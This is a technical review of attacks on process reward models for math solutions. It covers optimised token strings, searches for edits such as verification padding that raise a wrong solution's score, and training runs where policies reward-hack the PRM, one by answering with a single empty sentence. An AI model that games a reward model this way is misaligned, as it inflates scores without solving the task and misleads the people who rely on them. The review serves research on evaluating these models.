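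(1/N) Σ_j R(x_j, τ_j, p) − λΩ(p), where Ω(p) = −Σ_i Σ_v p_{i,v} ln p_{i,v}

The first term is the PRM's average score over N flawed traces τ_j for problems x_j, with the string p added to each. Ω is the entropy of the string. A position contributes 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens share it equally. The weight λ rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 iterations, so the search tries mixtures of tokens early and moves to single tokens later.

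Ω sums the entropy over all positions, so the penalty grows with the length of the string. With 100 tokens and λ at 0.1, an average entropy of 0.1 per position gives a penalty of 1.0, which equals the full range of a score between 0 and 1. Late in the run, the optimiser may lower the score to bring each position closer to a single token.

The mixture's score only approximates the score that real text would get, so some strings drawn from the final probabilities may fail. Guo and colleagues therefore draw several and test each one.

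### One string, sixteen solutions

The researchers optimised strings of 1, 50 and 100 tokens on eight flawed traces for problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. They then added the same strings to eight traces for problems from the 2025 exam. A string that works only on the 2024 traces may depend on details of those solutions, whereas one that also works on the 2025 traces shows a more general weakness in the PRM.

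| PRM | Traces | No string | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 2024 (optimised) | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| | 2025 (unseen) | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 2024 (optimised) | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| | 2025 (unseen) | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 2024 (optimised) | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| | 2025 (unseen) | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

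The attack on Skywork-1.5B clearly worked. The sample is only eight traces, but one or two of them could not account for the whole effect. Scores range from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.924 after the attack, so at least seven of the eight must have been above 0.5. Before the attack, at most four were. The successful strings consist mostly of connecting words and formatting tokens.

Skywork-7B's scores rose by at most 0.070 on average on the unseen traces, and a rise of 0.56 on a single trace could account for that. *Reward Under Attack* suggests that the larger model's size gives it some protection. An optimiser that stalled early would also explain why the string raised scores about as much on the unseen traces as on the ones used to find it, and why 100 tokens did no better than 50. Adding the successful Skywork-1.5B string to the larger model's inputs would be a useful second test and would take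 little compute.

### How wide the high-scoring region is

The researchers also tested whether a high score depends on the exact string. They perturbed each string, plotted the average score as a surface and calculated the volume beneath it. For Skywork-1.5B with 100 tokens, the volume was 1.495 around the optimised string and 0.689 around a random one. They conclude that the optimised string sits on a wide peak, which would matter in training because a policy is more likely to come across a large region than a single point.

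Volume is a poor measure of width, however, because it also depends on height. A flat surface with a height of 0.4 over an area of 4 has a volume of 1.6, and so does a plateau with a height of 0.9 that covers less than half of that area and drops to zero elsewhere. Qwen had the largest volume of the three PRMs, 1.570, even though its optimised score was only 0.437.

The plots appear to cover an area of 4. In the published results, Qwen's volume with one token is 1.420, exactly four times its score of 0.355, and no optimised string has a volume more than four times its score. If the area is 4, the average height around the 100-token string is 90% of the string's own score for Qwen but 39% for Skywork-1.5B. Qwen's surface would then be low and nearly flat, while Skywork's peak would be tall and fairly steep. Dividing the volume by the area and then by the string's score would separate the peak's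 width from its height. Randomly swapping a few tokens and rescoring the trace would be a more direct test, because a policy can write those strings.

### Did Qwen resist the attack?

*Reward Under Attack* reports that Qwen "resists optimization entirely" and credits the minimum, on the grounds that raising one step's score pushes another's down.

The attack was supposed to maximise the score on the 2024 traces, but the score finished at 0.437, compared with 0.658 for the unaltered traces. Robustness would explain a failure to raise the score, but not why the optimisation produced a string that did worse than no string, unless every possible string lowers the score.

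The baseline looks doubtful. Adding one optimised token lowered the 2024 average by 0.303, so at least three of the eight traces must have scored lower. On the 2025 traces, the same token raised the average by 0.022. The volume around a random token was 1.420, the same as around the optimised one, which suggests that the choice of token hardly mattered. In the same paper's tests with fixed edits, removing the question lowered Qwen's score by only 0.07 on average. One possible explanation is that the attack code formats the input differently from the code that produced the baseline. If the untouched traces would score about 0.355 in the attack code, the 100-token string raised their score slightly.

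The attack on Qwen also differed from the one on the Skywork models. For Skywork, whose trace score is the last step's score, the researchers appended the string to the end of each solution. This wouldn't work for Qwen, because its trace score is the lowest step score and text at the end can't raise the score of an earlier step. They instead put the string between the question and the solution, which was further from the scores it had to change.

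The distance between the adversarial tokens and the model's output can greatly affect an attack's success. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested attacks meant to make chat models produce toxic text. Against a LLaMA model, Guo and colleagues' method succeeded 10% of the time with the adversarial tokens after the user's question and 1% with the tokens before it. The success rate of a second method, ARCA, fell from 61% to 2%. Changing a PRM's score is a different task, but these results are a reason not to treat the Qwen and Skywork attacks as directly comparable.

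### When the gradient gives no direction

Taking the minimum of the step scores also makes gradients less useful. If the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, the gradient depends only on the 0.2. If a change lowers the 0.6, the gradient doesn't reflect this until that step becomes the new minimum, and the optimiser may then alternate between the two steps.

Confident scores are also a problem because they shrink the gradient. When a PRM converts a raw score to a probability p, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.001. In an average over eight traces, those with the lowest probabilities therefore have almost no influence on the search.

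*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied this kind of failure in image classifiers. Gradients are obfuscated when following them doesn't lead to a successful attack even though one exists. They may be missing, wrong, random, or too small or large to use. The paper examined nine published defences, seven of which relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Nobody designed Qwen's PRM to block gradients, but the paper notes that a model's design can do so unintentionally.

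They list five warning signs:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks without gradients work better than attacks with them.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails.
- Random sampling finds successes that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget for changes doesn't help.

The Qwen results show the last sign, since 50 tokens did no better than one. Shihab and Afrin found exploits against Qwen under the minimum without using gradients, which is weaker evidence of the second sign because almost all the exploits were tiny and the edits could change the solution itself. Checking for the other three signs would require new runs. Even a clean result on all five wouldn't rule out gradient obfuscation, since Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases.

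### Runs that would separate robustness from a weak attack

The most informative test is to run the attack on a problem with a known solution. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* did this with GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers used brute force to find inputs that made it produce a rare token, then checked whether the attacks could find any input that did the same. Guo and colleagues' method succeeded in 3.1% of the tests, and in 9.5% when it could use ten times as many tokens. GPT-2 would have looked robust to anyone who ran only this attack.

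The same check is practical for a PRM when the string is one token long. Qwen's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so scoring every token on all eight traces takes about 1.2 million evaluations. The tester can then see how close the optimiser came to the best token.

| Run on Qwen | Result that points to a weak attack or faulty test |
|---|---|
| Score the untouched traces with the attack's own code | The average is near 0.355 instead of 0.658 |
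| Insert neutral text, such as the question repeated, in the same place | It scores higher than the optimised string |
| Score every single token | Many tokens beat the optimiser's choice |
| Replace the minimum with a smooth version and use raw scores in place of probabilities | The true minimum now rises |
| Restart from several random strings, with more iterations | Results vary widely or keep improving |
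| Attack Skywork-1.5B with the string before the solution and the minimum as the trace score | Skywork-1.5B now appears to resist too |

A smooth minimum gives every step some influence on the gradient. One version is −(1/β) ln Σ_i exp(−βr_i), where r_i is the score of step i and a higher β brings the result closer to the true minimum. For scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 with β = 5, the step scoring 0.2 gets about 86% of the weight and the step scoring 0.6 gets about 12%, so the optimiser takes both into account. The tester should use this formula only to guide the search and judge the final string by the true minimum.

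*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) provides automatic checks for several other faults. One detects gradients of zero. Another flags an attack whose best result improved during the last ten iterations by at least 1% of its total progress. A third flags an attack that fools a stand-in for the model but not the model itself. In a PRM test, the stand-in is the mixture of tokens, so the tester should compare the mixture's score with that of the final text. Pintor and colleagues stress that passing every check doesn't prove a model robust, because a stronger attack may still succeed.

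Even a careful attack needs to be adapted to its target. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly argues that language model defences tested only on fixed sets of attacks shouldn't count as robust.

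If Qwen's score still didn't rise after all these runs, a tester could reasonably call the model resistant to inserted strings of up to 100 tokens on these traces. The current results show only that one attack, with one set of settings, failed.

### What an unnatural string means for training

A successful string doesn't show that a policy would learn to write it. Reinforcement learning reinforces text that the policy has already produced, and a policy may never produce an unnatural string. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model also reduces the reward for such strings.

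Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, estimated this cost for an outcome reward model. They optimised strings against it and calculated how likely a Llama chat model was to write the best one. The natural logarithm of that probability was about −1,340. A policy that wrote the string 1% of the time would drift from the original by

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.35 nats

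where a nat is the unit for this kind of drift. Its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary samples would cause roughly the same drift, and Kwa and colleagues note that selecting ordinary text for high reward gains far more.

A policy may be more likely to produce the Skywork-1.5B strings, since they contain many ordinary connecting words. A tester can check by calculating the strings' probability under the policy that the developer plans to train. The estimate also applies only to one exact string. If many similar strings score highly, the relevant figure is their combined probability, because the policy could find any of them.

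A failed string attack also gives little reassurance that the PRM is safe to train against. The attack could only add text to a flawed solution, but a policy can rewrite the solution or leave it out. One policy trained against this same Qwen PRM left it out and ended up with a perfect score for a single empty sentence.

Guo and colleagues' original method penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability, so the search favours fluent strings. A tester could make the test more relevant to training by applying this penalty with the developer's own policy as the language model, repeating the attack at several penalty strengths, and plotting the score gain against the string's probability. A large gain from text that the policy already generates fairly often would be a much stronger warning than 0.924 from a string it might never generate.

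## Searching for edits that raise the score of a wrong solution

Gradient attacks need the PRM's weights and tend to produce text that no policy would generate. A search that uses only the PRM's scores can instead try many readable edits on each solution and keep those that score best. In August 2026, Shihab and Afrin ran such a search for exploits, which are edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score.

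A search that kept only the best edit might return many versions of one trick, so the researchers used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a few features and divides their possible values into cells, and the algorithm keeps the best result found in each cell. An engineer looking for fast robots, with height and weight as the features, would get the fastest tall, heavy robot, the fastest short, light one, and so on.

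### Five types of edit at five strengths

Each of Shihab and Afrin's 25 cells combines one of five types of edit with one of five strengths. The table's examples are illustrative and apply to a solution to a problem whose correct answer is 72.

| Type of edit | Example | What a higher strength adds |
|---|---|---|
| Confident conclusion | The answer becomes 74, followed by "The total is therefore certainly 74" | More concluding text |
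| Verification padding | The answer becomes 74, followed by checks such as "Half of 48 is indeed 24" | More checks |
| Authoritative wrapper | "By the rules of addition, the total is rigorously 74" | More formal language |
| Nearby overwrite | 72 becomes 74, with no other change | A larger numerical change |
| Repeated assertion | "The total is 74", several times | More repetitions |

The search treats each solution as follows:

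1. Check that the original answer matches the answer key, and skip the solution if it doesn't.
2. Apply one edit of each type to the solution.
3. Check that a program can read each new answer and that the answer is wrong.
4. Score each edited solution with the PRM, calculate its gain over the original, and store the edit in its cell.
5. Pick a filled cell at random and either change the type of its edit or move the strength up or down by one level.
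6. Apply this new edit to the original solution, then check and score it. Store it if its cell is empty or if it has a larger gain than the edit already there.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until 40 such edits have used up the budget.

This makes 45 edits per solution. Shihab and Afrin ran the search separately for the mean and the minimum of the step scores. They also kept a shared archive of the largest gain in each cell across all solutions.

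### One solution in the search

In a problem from *Grade School Math 8K* (GSM8K), Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The dataset's solution has two steps: 48/2 = 24 clips in May, then 48 + 24 = 72 in total. The scores below are invented. Each level of strength adds one check.

| Version | Step scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, answer 72 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.850 | 0.80 |
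| Nearby overwrite, answer 74 | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.30 |
| Padding with three checks, answer 74 | 0.90, 0.30, then 0.98 three times | 0.828 | 0.30 |
| Padding with four checks, answer 74 | 0.90, 0.30, then 0.98 four times | 0.853 | 0.30 |
| Padding with five checks, answer 74 | 0.90, 0.30, then 0.98 five times | 0.871 | 0.30 |

The overwrite fails because the PRM detects the false sum. Adding three checks recovers most of the lost score but still leaves the wrong solution below its original score. The search stores this edit anyway because its cell was empty. If the search later picks that cell and raises the strength by one, the fourth check raises the mean to 0.853, and the edit becomes an exploit with a gain of 0.003. A fifth check increases the gain to 0.021. None of these edits is an exploit under the minimum, which stays at 0.30.

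### Results for Qwen's PRM

In a first run on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Shihab and Afrin tested 67 GSM8K solutions. They found 16 exploits when a solution's score was the mean of its step scores and none when it was the minimum. The true rate under the minimum could still be as high as 4.4%, at 95% confidence, and one exploit did appear in a larger run. Shihab and Afrin then repeated the test on MATH-500, which has harder problems.

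| Problems | Solutions tested | Rule | Exploits | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 107 | Mean | 44 | 0.294 |
| GSM8K | 107 | Minimum | 1 | not given |
| MATH-500 | 82 | Mean | 41 | 0.232 |
| MATH-500 | 82 | Minimum | 19 | 0.020 |

Switching from the mean to the minimum nearly eliminated exploits on GSM8K. On MATH-500 it removed only about half of them, but the largest remaining score gain was less than a tenth of the largest gain under the mean.

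Many of the exploits included in the mean are also small. The next table shows how many problems had at least one exploit above each threshold, calculated from the published rates. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Gain above | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, out of 107 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| MATH-500, out of 82 | 19 | 17 | – | – | 2 | – |

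The size of a gain depends partly on the original score. Since the mean can't exceed 1, the solution that gained 0.294 must have started at 0.706 or lower, so the PRM had already underrated a correct solution. If it started at 0.60, the exploit reached 0.894 and would still lose a Best-of-N selection to another correct solution that scored 0.95. Reporting each exploit's final score would show how many could win.

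Because of the same limit, the 89 GSM8K problems without an exploit are weaker evidence that the PRM is robust. When a correct solution already scores 0.99, its score can barely rise, even if the PRM would give 0.98 to a padded wrong version.

An example in Qwen's documentation shows how steps after an error can score highly. Neighbours put 18 pink flamingos on a lawn, repaint a third of them white, and add 18 more pink ones. The question is how many more pink flamingos there are than white ones. The second step of the solution does not subtract the repainted birds from the pink total, so the final answer is 30 instead of 24. The PRM gives the four steps scores of 1.0, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.0.

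The reward model assigns a low score to the false step but nearly the maximum score to the two steps that build on it. The mean step score is 0.79 and the minimum is 0.19. An attacker who pads a wrong solution relies on this behaviour.

### What the control shows about persuasive wording

Neutral padding alone produced 47 exploits in the control with plainer edits, so padding can raise the mean without fake verification. Persuasive wording may still add to the effect. Comparing the control with the main run can't settle this, because they contained different numbers of padding edits and a count of exploits doesn't measure the size of the gains. A tester could isolate the effect of wording by adding the same number of steps to the same wrong solution, once as neutral filler and once as false verification, and comparing the gains.

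The control's three corruptions without padding produced no exploits, but they are also a small sample. A program made these simple edits, and a language model asked to write a more convincing error might produce exploits.

Shihab and Afrin attribute all exploits to verification padding in their limitations section. This may be true of the 20 exploits they used in a later repair experiment, but it can't be true of the main GSM8K run, where they found exploits in ten cells. Each type of edit has only five cells, so at least two types must have worked. Confident conclusions and repeated assertions also add text, so they may have worked in the same way as padding.

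### Tiny gains in the RLHFlow PRM

The search recorded 645 exploits against an RLHFlow PRM using the mean step score and 675 using the minimum. The exploits filled all 25 cells, but none raised the score by more than 0.005.

Many tiny gains suggest that the PRM's scores barely move when the answer becomes wrong. That would itself be a failure, so the small size of the gains doesn't necessarily mean that the PRM is robust. If it reacted strongly to wrong answers, most edits would lower its score a lot, and few would end up just above the original. The average score change across all the edits, including the falls, would show how strongly it reacts.

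The way Shihab and Afrin obtained the scores may have contributed. According to RLHFlow's *RLHF-Reward-Modeling*, the PRM was trained on conversations in which the user presents one step at a time and the assistant replies to each with a plus or minus sign. Shihab and Afrin instead gave the PRM all the steps so far at once and asked whether the last one was correct. A model can respond less sharply to a format it did not see in training.

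The choice of problems may also matter. RLHFlow built the PRM's training data from GSM8K's training problems, and Shihab and Afrin took their GSM8K solutions from the same set. The PRM had probably seen other solutions to these problems, which could make its scores unusually stable. Rescoring the edits in the original conversation format, on problems from GSM8K's test set, would test both explanations.

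RLHFlow averages the step scores when choosing answers, so the mean is the relevant rule for its PRM, whereas Qwen's developers multiply the scores.

### Do exploits transfer between PRMs?

Shihab and Afrin also tested whether the exploits they had found against one PRM under the mean transferred to the other. They counted an exploit as transferring if the second PRM also scored the wrong solution above the correct one, by any margin. All of the Qwen exploits transferred to RLHFlow, and 93% of the RLHFlow exploits transferred to Qwen.

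The transfer from Qwen to RLHFlow suggests that padding moves both PRMs' scores in the same direction. It doesn't show that an attacker could do much harm with padding, because a gain of 0.294 on Qwen that shrank to 0.001 on RLHFlow would still count as transfer.

The 93% figure is hard to reconcile with the search results. If it covers all 645 RLHFlow exploits, about 600 of them also work on Qwen, but the search against Qwen found only 44, even though it used the same types of edit on the same 107 solutions. If the figure covers only the strongest exploit in each of RLHFlow's 25 cells, about 23 cells contain an exploit that works on Qwen, but the search against Qwen found exploits in only ten.

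A small or unrepresentative sample of RLHFlow exploits could explain the gap. Until Shihab and Afrin publish how many exploits they tested and how large the gains were, the 93% is weak evidence that attacks carry over to Qwen.

### Random and exhaustive search did as well

Shihab and Afrin compared MAP-Elites with three simpler methods, allowing each method 45 edits per problem. Random search tries edits at random, exhaustive search works through the whole grid, and single-objective search looks only for the largest gain. The table shows the results for 54 GSM8K problems set aside for evaluation.

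| Search method | Average best gain per problem | Share of cells with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 0.021 | 40% |
| Random | 0.022 | 40% |
| Exhaustive | 0.024 | 48% |
| Single-objective | 0.009 | 18% |

Random and exhaustive search did at least as well as MAP-Elites on both measures. In another comparison, random and exhaustive search each found exploits in 48% of the cells, against 40% for MAP-Elites and 12% for single-objective search. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show a need for MAP-Elites on a grid of this size.

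The size of the grid explains the result. In the first Qwen run, MAP-Elites reached an average of 18 of the 25 cells per solution, because many of its 45 edits landed in cells it had already visited. Picking a cell at random 45 times would reach about 21 on average, and trying each cell once would cover all 25 with 20 edits left over.

Mouret and Clune write that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when the user can move directly from one cell to another, because an exhaustive search is then possible. A robot's designer can't easily do this, since the speed, weight and energy use of a design may be unknown until someone simulates it. In the PRM test, the tester chooses the type and strength of each edit, and so knows the cell in advance.

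MAP-Elites would be more likely to help if a language model rewrote the solutions freely. The tester would then learn which cell a rewrite belonged to only after reading it, and could ask the model to vary the best rewrites found so far. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) used the algorithm in this kind of setting to generate varied prompts that make language models misbehave. Its features were still fixed in advance, which its limitations section lists as a weakness. A grid helps testers organise the attacks they have thought of, but it doesn't show them which types of attack they have missed.

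### Visited, exploited and repaired cells

The share of grid cells a test covers may not be a good measure of how thorough the test was. Shihab and Afrin distinguish three kinds of coverage.

| A cell is | Condition | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Visited | The tester has scored at least one valid edit in it | Whether another edit in the cell would gain more |
| Exploited | Its strongest known edit gains more than the chosen threshold | How many other exploits it contains |
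| Certified as repaired | After retraining, no edit in it can gain more than a stated amount, ε | Nothing about the size of the worst gain, if the proof is sound |

A developer wants a high share of visited cells, which means the search was broad, and a low share of exploited cells, which means few kinds of edit work. For Qwen under the mean, Shihab and Afrin found exploits in ten cells on GSM8K and eight on MATH-500, and certified none as repaired. If a new search after retraining finds no exploit in a cell, that cell becomes a candidate for certification, though an exploit may still exist.

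Researchers testing image classifiers have also found coverage to be a poor guide to robustness. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) studied measures such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of test images activates. Neuron coverage correlated weakly and negatively (−0.16 to −0.29) with a standard estimate of robustness.

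### What repairing some of the cells proves

Shihab and Afrin prove a bound on the exploits that could remain after a developer repairs some of the cells. Let the severity of a cell be the largest gain that any edit in it can achieve. The bound uses four quantities:

- ρ is the share of cells repaired.
- ε is an upper limit on the severity of every repaired cell.
- U is the highest severity among the other cells before the repair.
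- ζ is the largest increase in severity that the repair causes in any of those other cells.

After the repair,

worst severity ≤ max(ε, U + ζ)

average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ)

share of cells with severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ

The proof is that a repaired cell has a severity of at most ε by definition, and the severity of any other cell started at U or less and rose by at most ζ.

Suppose a developer repairs 20 of the 25 cells, with ε = 0.02, U = 0.30 and ζ = 0.05. Then at most five cells have a severity above 0.02, the average severity is at most 0.086, and the worst is at most 0.35. Repairing four more cells would lower the limit on the average to about 0.033, but the limit on the worst would stay at 0.35 if the remaining cell were the one with U = 0.30.

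It might seem that repairing 96% of the cells should remove about 96% of the worst-case risk. A simple counterexample shows why it need not:

- Every one of 25 cells starts with a severity of 0.6.
- The developer repairs 24 of them perfectly, and the last one still has a severity of 0.6.

No formula based only on the share of repaired cells can rule this out. Shihab and Afrin also illustrate the problem with a simulated grid of 576 cells, whose severities form a few smooth hills with a little noise and a maximum of 1. They ran MAP-Elites on the grid and then set the severity of every visited cell to 0.0167, as if a repair had worked perfectly there. At 96% coverage, the worst remaining cell had a severity of 0.616. The proportional rule would have predicted about 0.057, which is 0.0167 plus 4% of the original maximum. The rule's prediction was still too low at 99.8% coverage, when only one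 cell was unvisited.

A search that reliably found the worst cells first would do better than the counterexample, but the developer would need evidence that it finds them in that order. MAP-Elites does not guarantee this order, because it picks which filled cell to build on at random, regardless of the gain there.

The value of U is also hard to obtain, because a search gives only a lower limit on severity. Shihab and Afrin put their Qwen results into the bound as an illustration, setting severity to zero for the fifteen cells without a known exploit. Assuming an ε of 0.02 for the other ten and no harmful side effects, they get a worst case of 0.02. But exhaustive search had found exploits in twelve cells, so at least two of those fifteen had exploits. Shihab and Afrin call the result a diagnostic, not a guarantee.

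The limit on the average can also mislead, because it gives every cell equal weight, while a policy in training will use whichever edits earn the most reward. If the edits in one unrepaired cell still raise the score, the policy could use them in most of its solutions. The paper includes a version with a separate weight for each cell, but a developer would have to know those weights before training the policy.

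### Extending the guarantee to untested edits

The second bound replaces the share of cells with the distance between edits. It assumes that similar edits produce similar gains. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving a distance d in its input changes its output by at most L × d. Let r be the largest distance from any possible edit to the nearest one the tester has checked, and let ε be the largest gain among the checked edits. Then

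worst gain ≤ ε + L × r

Every unchecked edit is within r of a checked one. The checked edit raises the score by at most ε, and moving from it to the unchecked edit can add at most L × r.

Under this bound, the spread of the checked edits matters more than their number. Shihab and Afrin define the distance between two cells as 1 if the types differ, plus 0.25 for each level by which the strengths differ. They set ε to 0.02 and L to 0.46, the highest rate of change they observed. The last two rows below are added calculations that use the same values.

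| Cells checked | r | Limit on the worst gain |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells | 1 | 0.48 |
| All 25 | 0 | 0.02 |
| *Added:* 5 cells, the middle strength of each type | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| *Added:* 10 cells, the second and fourth strengths of each type | 0.25 | 0.135 |

The top 20 cells apparently left out a whole type of edit, so checking them gave no better limit than checking five. Checking five cells spread across all the types would have roughly halved the limit.

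None of these figures is a guarantee, because nobody knows the values of ε, L and r for solutions written in ordinary language. The distance in the table compares only the type and strength of edits, so two edits in the same cell are at distance zero even if they apply to different problems. In the Qwen search, one edit raised the score by 0.294, while edits of the same type and strength gained nothing on most other problems. No value of L can account for this difference, because the distance it multiplies is zero.

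A finer measure of distance, such as the number of changed characters, would separate these edits but make L large. Changing one digit can make a true step false, and a good PRM should then give a much lower score. L therefore has to be larger for a PRM that is better at catching such errors.

Measuring distance between the vectors inside the PRM doesn't solve the problem either. PRMs built from language models use self-attention, and *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard self-attention has no finite L if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A PRM's fixed vocabulary and maximum length limit its inputs, so a finite L does exist. But the known bounds on L grow with both the length of the text and the size of the vectors, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, explains.

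*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) measured this growth in the attention layers of the early language models BERT and GPT-2. On ordinary text, L grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so it doubled when the text became sixteen times as long. On inputs built to be difficult, which a worst-case guarantee has to cover, L grew with the square root of the length, so it doubled when the input became four times as long.

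Bounds for single layers also multiply when the layers are stacked. If each of 28 layers could at most double a change in its input, the bound for the whole stack would be 2²⁸, or about 268 million. Since the PRM's scores lie between 0 and 1, any limit above 1 on how much a score can change is useless. The true L may be far smaller, but observing pairs of edits, as Shihab and Afrin did, can only give a lower bound on it.

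The value of r depends on every wrong solution that someone could write. A vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens. Most are nonsense, but nobody has a list of the sensible ones or a way to confirm that each is close to an edit already checked.

A single abrupt change between the checked points can also invalidate the guarantee. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) derives a bound of almost the same form, ε + 2Lρ, for learned models of physical systems, where ρ is the spacing of the test points. The factor of 2 appears because both the system and the model can change between those points. The bound does not cover contact with a wall, because motion then changes too abruptly for any finite L.

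The value of 0.02 for ε was an assumption about how well a repair would work. When Shihab and Afrin later tested repairs on new problems, the largest remaining gains were between 0.177 and 0.212.

For a fixed list of edits and problems, a tester can find the exact worst case by scoring every edit on every solution, so this bound isn't needed. If each of the 25 cells had one fixed wording, this would take 2,675 queries for all 107 GSM8K solutions.

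## Training a model against the reward model

A closed-loop test trains a policy on the PRM's scores and measures the policy's true accuracy during training. If the scores rise but accuracy doesn't, the policy is reward hacking. The tester doesn't have to think of the exploit first, as they would when applying fixed edits or searching a grid of them. The test requires at least one training run, and usually two or three.

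### How to run the test

1. Choose a policy that solves some of the problems and fails on many others. Set aside several hundred problems that it will never train on.
2. Train the policy on the PRM's scores, using the developer's own aggregation rule, step divisions, length limit and penalty for drifting from the original model.
3. Train a second copy of the policy with the same settings, but replace the PRM's score with a check against the answer key.
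4. At regular intervals, record each copy's PRM score and true accuracy on the held-out problems. Record the length of the solutions, the number of steps and the share that reach a final answer as well.
5. Continue for at least as long as the developer plans to train.
6. When the PRM score and the accuracy part, read samples from before and after that point.

The choice of problems matters because an answer check gives GRPO no training signal when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers contains both correct and wrong answers with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this is 94% when p is 0.3 but only 8% when p is 0.01. On very hard problems, even a perfect reward would barely improve a policy in a short training run.

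The copy trained on checked answers shows whether the policy can learn from these problems at all. If its accuracy also stays flat, the flat accuracy of the PRM-trained copy is only weak evidence against the PRM. Training a third copy on random rewards is also useful, because accuracy can improve during training for reasons unrelated to the reward.

The held-out set needs to be fairly large. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 problems and about 2 with 500.

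### Two runs on competition problems

*Reward Under Attack* used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on problems from AIME 2024, with the PRM's score as the only reward. It ran the training once with Skywork-1.5B as the PRM and once with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| PRM used as the reward | PRM score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% |
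| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the peak in the Skywork run amounts to about one solved problem.

The policy trained on Qwen's PRM ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, and since it is the only step, its score is also the lowest step score. The PRM scored the step correctly, but the training failed because the reward didn't depend on whether the policy answered the question.

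The policy trained on Skywork's PRM kept writing full solutions, which the paper describes as elaborate but flawed. In this case the PRM did misjudge them. This PRM was also the easiest to fool with optimised token strings.

### How much of the gain was style?

The researchers then tried to find out what the Skywork-trained policy had learned. They reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, without changing the mathematics, and scored the solutions again.

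| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Training raised the average score by 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of this gain, which the paper attributes to style. It calls the remaining 57% a content component.

"Content" here means only what survived the rewording, which isn't necessarily better reasoning. Rewording doesn't change the number of steps or the overall shape of a solution, so a policy that had learned to write longer solutions, or to end on a firm conclusion, would keep its higher score. Accuracy on the training problems had hardly moved, so most of the remaining 57% could also be score inflation.

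The 43% could also be too high, because rewording might lower the score of any solution. Rewording the original policy's solutions would have measured this. The effect is probably small, since rewording lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average in the paper's tests with fixed edits. Those tests used different solutions and a different PRM, though. Marking the AIME 2025 answers right or wrong would have been the most direct check on the content component.

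### What flat accuracy shows on very hard problems

The policy could solve almost none of these problems before training, so even rewarding it for correct answers would have reinforced little. The researchers didn't train a copy of the policy with that reward, so we can't tell from their runs whether a better reward would have raised accuracy.

The runs still show that the Skywork PRM gave an average score above 0.8 to solutions that were almost all wrong, which is a failure however hard the problems are. The Qwen run also shows a clear failure, because no reasonable reward should score an empty sentence above an attempt. To measure how much accuracy a policy loses when it is trained against a PRM instead of the alternatives, a developer needs problems that the policy can learn to solve.

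### Adding up the step scores or taking the lowest

Cheng and colleagues used easier problems and included a run on checked answers. They trained several policies on about 8,000 problems from the MATH training data. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, already solved 71.8% of MATH-500. The rewards came from their own PRM, trained on PRM800K's human labels. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 57.5, a good result for early 2025, so an unusually weak PRM doesn't explain the failures in these runs.

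Their method, PURE, changes how training gives credit to each step. In the usual sum form, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In the min form, if step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets that score as its credit, and later steps get 0. To approximate this, PURE multiplies each step score r_i by a weight,

exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

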